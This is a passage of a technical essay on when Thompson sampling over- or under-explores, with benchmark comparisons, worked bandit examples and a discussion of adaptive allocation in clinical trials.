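In most of the newest comparisons, Thompson sampling does worse than its rivals. *BOReFT* (2026) reports results on Semantle, a game that scores each guess by how close it is in meaning to a hidden word. Expected improvement, in a logarithmic form that is easier to maximise numerically, found 14 of 30 hidden words, UCB found 10, and Thompson sampling found 5. With so few words, chance could explain the gap between 10 and 5, but probably not the gap between 14 and 5.

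*Bayesian Optimisation Using Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) reports a larger test of four acquisition functions, including Thompson sampling and expected improvement, on 47 benchmark functions. The paper's own model performed best when combined with a lower confidence bound, the equivalent of UCB for minimisation, and this combination gave the best results overall. The paper attributes this to less exploration of highly uncertain regions.

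*How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* (2026) compared searches that began with different numbers of random readings, from 0 to 40. With three inputs and 500 runs per setting, expected improvement, UCB and probability of improvement all came closer to the maximum than Thompson sampling, whatever the number of initial readings. That number hardly affected Thompson sampling's results, possibly because its own early choices are already so scattered that replacing them with random readings makes little difference. The test functions were themselves drawn from an approximate Gaussian process, so a badly wrong model is unlikely to explain why Thompson sampling did worse.

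Thompson sampling sometimes beats UCB. In *Robust Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference via Sampling-Based Adaptive Active Learning (SALE)* (2026), it had a lower average regret than UCB on three functions with a single peak, though a third rule, AO, did better still. AO's median regret was 15 to 30 per cent below Thompson sampling's and 40 to 53 per cent below UCB's. AO and Thompson sampling found almost equally good best points, so AO's advantage lay in the quality of the other points it tried.

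These comparisons depend partly on the multiplier in UCB, so Thompson sampling may beat one version of UCB and lose to another.

Sugiura, Takeuchi and Takeno (2026), in *Randomized Kriging Believer for Parallel Bayesian Optimization with Regret Bounds*, found that Thompson sampling often did worse than their method when several trials ran in parallel, probably because it explored too much. This happened even though Thompson sampling's independent draws spread the trials automatically, which should be an advantage. Their method uses a posterior draw to fill in a plausible result for each unfinished trial, then applies a rule such as UCB or PIMS as if those results were real. The filled-in results lower the uncertainty around the unfinished trials, so the next trial tends to go elsewhere.

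In 100 repetitions of each test, the versions with UCB and PIMS always did at least as well as parallel Thompson sampling. Filling in missing results would not change Thompson sampling, because drawing those results first and then a function consistent with them gives the same distribution as drawing the function directly.

In their 2023 paper on PIMS, Takeno and colleagues measured the over-exploration. They drew functions of four inputs from a known Gaussian process with prior standard deviation 1 and recorded the posterior standard deviation at each chosen point. The process's length scale sets how quickly the correlation between two points falls with distance.

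| Length scale | Correlation between neighbouring grid points | Average standard deviation at PIMS's choices | Average at Thompson sampling's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

With the shorter length scale, Thompson sampling chose points about which the experimenter knew almost nothing, even though the search ran for 200 readings. The grid had 10,000 points and each reading provided information about only a few neighbours, so many unexplored points could still come out highest in a draw. Thompson sampling found worse points than PIMS in this test, and it also did worse than PIMS on two standard functions with many peaks and on two models of chemical reactions. Expected improvement also did badly on the chemical models.

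The same pattern appeared in 2020, when Berk and colleagues found that their randomised UCB rule generally did much better than Thompson sampling on four synthetic functions. Most of these benchmarks score the best point found within a few hundred readings, which suits expected improvement. They show that Thompson sampling is often a poor choice for a short search, but provide less evidence about total reward over a long experiment.

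### Many mediocre arms and little time

Probability matching can over-explore even without a Gaussian process. Suppose one arm is known to be good, and each of fifty others independently has a 5 per cent chance of being better. The known arm is the maximiser only if all fifty are worse, which has probability 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7 per cent. Probability matching therefore gives the known arm only about 8 per cent of the plays and divides the other 92 per cent among the fifty, with less than 2 per cent going to each.

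Whether this is a mistake depends on how many plays remain. Suppose the known arm is worth 1, and the value of each other arm has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 1. If one play reveals an arm's value, finding a better arm takes 20 plays on average. Each of these plays yields 1 less on average than the known arm, and the better arm yields about 0.25 more, so it takes about 80 further plays to make up the loss of 20. With only 30 plays in total, the experimenter should usually stay with the known arm, but the matching probabilities do not depend on how many plays remain.

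A different acquisition function doesn't necessarily help. Expected improvement gives the known arm a score of zero here, and UCB with a multiplier above 1.64 chooses an uncertain arm. PIMS also chooses an uncertain arm whenever the draw's maximum is above 1, which happens 92 per cent of the time.

Tempered matching, which allocates plays in proportion to a power of the maximiser probabilities, works better. Squaring the probabilities raises the known arm's share of plays to 26 per cent, and cubing them raises it to 59 per cent. The experimenter can also pick ten of the fifty uncertain arms at random and ignore the rest. The known arm then gets 60 per cent of the plays, and there is still a 40 per cent chance that the ten include a better arm.

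Russo, Tse and Van Roy proposed another remedy, satisficing Thompson sampling, in 2017. It aims for an arm close enough to the best, so the experimenter doesn't have to test all the others. This suits short experiments, but the experimenter has to decide how large a shortfall is acceptable. Near the end of an experiment with a known length, switching to the arm with the highest posterior mean is simpler.

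### Too many dimensions

In high-dimensional problems, probability matching over-explores, and the maximum of a posterior draw is also hard to find. A common approach is to draw the function's values at up to about 10,000 candidate points and try the best of them. Fan and Pleiss (2026), in *Adaptive Candidate Point Thompson Sampling for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, explain that these candidates become exponentially sparse as inputs are added. Suppose there are 60 inputs, the best point so far lies in the middle of the domain, and improving on it requires moving every input in the right direction. A random candidate does this with probability 1/2⁶⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸.

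The standard remedy, called RAASP, starts from the best measured point and changes only about 20 of its inputs at a time. Fan and Pleiss's method, ACTS, also uses the slope of the posterior draw:

1. It draws the slope at the best measured point from the posterior.
2. It places candidates only where every input moves uphill according to that slope.
3. It draws the values at the candidates jointly, given the slope, and tries the highest.

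The values are still an exact draw from the posterior, but the draw's overall maximum may lie outside the candidate region, so the method doesn't match the maximiser probabilities exactly. Because the slope is random, the search can move in different directions in later rounds, and Fan and Pleiss prove that it eventually gets arbitrarily close to the global maximum.

The table shows average final results on four of their problems, where higher is better. RAASP and ACTS searched inside a trust region, a box around the best point that grows when the search succeeds and shrinks when it fails.

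| Problem | Inputs | Pathwise draws | RAASP | ACTS | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover path | 60 | −0.33 | 2.36 | 2.87 | 3.09 |
| Car design | 124 | −227.8 | −225.1 | −215.8 | −217.9 |
| Tuning a classifier | 388 | −0.21 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Molecule design | 256 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Pathwise conditioning, which did very well in the earlier tests by Wilson and colleagues, came last on all four problems. Fan and Pleiss note that the number of waves it needs can grow quickly with the number of inputs. ACTS came close to expected improvement or beat it on the first three problems, but was clearly worse on the fourth. Thompson sampling can therefore compete in high dimensions if the experimenter restricts the search region.

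Fan and Pleiss argue that the restriction helps because ACTS maximises the draws better, not simply because it reduces exploration. They found higher maxima with ACTS than with other ways of placing the same number of candidates. Its successive choices were also often farther apart than those of RAASP in a trust region, so purely local search is unlikely to explain the benefit.

### Informative arms that never win

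In the earlier example, matching almost never chose the setting worth 10θ − 100, although a reading there was the most informative. An example from Russo and Van Roy shows how much reward matching can lose by neglecting informative choices. Suppose one of 100 arms always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. An extra arm gives 1/(2θ), where θ is now the number of the winning arm. One play of the extra arm reveals the winner, but its reward is never more than 1/2, so it has zero probability of being the maximiser and matching never plays it.

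An experimenter who matches probabilities has to try the ordinary arms one by one, and loses 49.5 rewards on average before finding the winner. Playing the extra arm first would lose less than one reward. Information-directed sampling fixes this by playing the extra arm first, because that arm's information ratio is about 0.2, compared with about 17 for an ordinary arm.

This problem is rare when each arm provides information only about itself, because playing an arm is then the best way to learn whether it is the maximiser. It matters more when one measurement can rule out many options at once, as a diagnostic test can.

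### Rewards that drift

If the rewards change over time, matching explores too little. Suppose arm A has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials and arm B in 400 of 1,000, and B's success rate then rises to 80 per cent. The model assumes constant rates, so it gives B a probability of about 10⁻²⁰ of being the better arm. The experimenter will practically never play B again or discover the change.

One remedy is to give old data less weight. If the experimenter multiplies all counts of successes and failures by 0.99 after each round, an arm's record never carries more weight than about 100 trials. After 300 rounds without a trial, B's record has shrunk to about 20 successes and 29 failures, and its maximiser probability has risen to about 1 per cent. After 500 rounds that probability would be about 15 per cent, so B would soon be tried again. Alternatively, the experimenter can use only the most recent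 results or, as Scott suggests, a model in which the success rates vary over time.

The drawback is that exploration never tapers off, so if the rewards are constant, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The rate of discounting old data should therefore match the speed of the drift, which the experimenter may not know. When rewards change too fast to learn, exploration is of little use.

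### Overconfident and wrong models

Whether the method explores too much or too little depends on how the model is wrong. A prior that is too optimistic leads to too much exploration. In Scott's simulations, the flat prior gave an untried arm an expected success rate of 50 per cent, although no true rate was above 10 per cent. That expectation falls to 9 per cent only after nine failures in a row. An advertiser with records of earlier campaigns could avoid most of this extra exploration by fitting the prior to the click rates in those records.

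A prior or posterior that is too narrow leads to too little exploration, which is more dangerous than too much. In Bayesian optimisation, a poor estimate of the length scale can cause either error. If the estimate is too short, nearby points seem unrelated and the search keeps exploring. If it is too long, a few readings seem to settle the shape of the whole function. Drawing the length scale from its own posterior before drawing the function accounts for this uncertainty but takes more computation.

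A model that shares information between arms can also be wrong about how they are related. Suppose a website tests a new font and a new image, with these true success rates:

| | Old image | New image |
|---|---|---|
| Old font | 8% | 7% |
| New font | 3% | 7.5% |

The original page is the best. But a model that adds separate effects for font and image, fitted to equal numbers of visitors on each page, predicts a success rate of 6.6 per cent for the original and 8.4 per cent for the old font with the new image. More visitors in the same proportions would narrow the uncertainty around these wrong predictions without correcting them. Comparing the predictions with the actual success rate on each page would reveal the problem. Adding an interaction, an extra effect for the combination of font and image, would fix it, but the interaction takes more data to estimate and so loses part of the gain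 that Scott found from sharing information.

### Clinical trials

Thompson proposed the rule for allocating patients, and its use in trials remains controversial. Cook, at the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center, describes the version given earlier, which uses a power of each treatment's probability of being the better one, along with a safety rule that closes a treatment to new patients if that probability falls too low.

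Supporters of probability matching argue that it gives more patients in a trial the better treatment. If one treatment succeeds in 45 per cent of patients and another in 25 per cent, splitting 200 patients equally gives 70 successes on average. Giving three quarters of them the better treatment raises the average to 80.

In 2003, Giles, Kantarjian and colleagues reported a leukaemia trial in which they shifted patients between three drug combinations as results came in. The standard combination succeeded in 10 of 18 patients, and the two new ones in 3 of 11 and 0 of 5. At the same success rates, an equal split of the 34 patients would have given about nine successes instead of 13. With so few patients, though, the true difference may have been smaller.

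If outcomes on both treatments are equally variable, splitting a given number of patients unequally reduces a trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference. A 75:25 split of 200 patients in favour of the better treatment is only as precise as an equal split of 150. Matching the precision of an equal split of 200 would take about 267 patients, of whom 67 would get the worse treatment instead of 100.

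However, patients outside the trial may be worse off because they wait longer for the result. Suppose 670 patients outside the trial need treatment while the extra 67 are enrolling, and half of the 670 get the worse treatment. The delay leads to about 67 fewer successes, whereas giving the better treatment to 33 more patients in and around the trial adds only about seven. The case for adaptive allocation is therefore strongest for rare diseases, where a large share of all patients take part.

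Adaptive allocation can increase power in a trial with several new treatments and a control. Suppose a trial divides 200 patients between a control and four new treatments. An equal split puts 40 in each group. If the control and the best new treatment instead get 70 each and the other three get 20 each, the comparison between the control and the best treatment is as precise as in an equally split trial with 350 patients. The designers have to protect the control group's share, because plain probability matching would reduce it if the control looked inferior.

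**Time trends.** Patients who join late may differ from those who join early. Suppose two treatments are equally good, but success rates rise from 30 per cent in the first half of the trial to 50 per cent in the second because the later patients are healthier. The first 100 patients are split equally, and treatment A looks better by chance, so it gets 80 of the next 100. A's expected overall success rate is then 42 per cent and B's is 36 per cent, although the treatments are equally good.

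Comparing the treatments separately within each half removes this bias, and Scott notes that a regression model can include time effects for the same purpose. The correction works only if the analyst divides the trial finely enough, and it uses the data less efficiently when the groups in a period differ greatly in size.

**Imbalance in the wrong direction.** Misleading early results can also cause probability matching to assign most patients to the worse treatment. Suppose the true success rates are 35 and 25 per cent and each treatment has had 25 patients. The worse treatment has more successes about 17.5 per cent of the time. In about 5 per cent of trials, its calculated probability of being the better treatment is above 80 per cent, so exact matching would give it more than 80 per cent of the next patients. In simulated 200-patient trials with these success rates, Thall, Fox and Wathen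 (2015), in *Statistical controversies in clinical research*, found about a 14 per cent chance that the worse treatment would get at least 20 more patients than the better one.

Damping the rule reduces this risk. With a power of one half, a treatment with an 80 per cent probability of being the maximiser receives 67 per cent of the next patients. Another option is to begin with a longer period of equal allocation. Both changes also reduce the possible benefit to patients.

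ESET, the trial of three drugs for prolonged seizures, used both safeguards. It allocated the first 300 patients equally and then used the damped formula given earlier. *Randomized Trial of Three Anticonvulsant Medications for Status Epilepticus* (Kapur, Elm and colleagues, 2019) reports that the drugs worked in 47, 45 and 46 per cent of patients, in groups of 145, 118 and 121 respectively. The imbalance between groups was modest, and adaptation had limited scope to help because the drugs were about equally effective.

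Assigning almost every patient to one treatment can leave doctors unconvinced that it is better, even when the rule has apparently chosen correctly. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) reports a trial of a heart-lung machine in newborn babies, using a related rule that makes a treatment more likely to be assigned after each success. All eleven babies put on the machine survived, and the only baby given conventional treatment died.

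With flat priors, these results give the machine a 98.9 per cent probability of being the better treatment. If the one baby in the control group had survived, the probability would have been 86 per cent. Almost all the trial's evidence about conventional treatment came from that one baby, and critics doubted that this was enough to settle the question.
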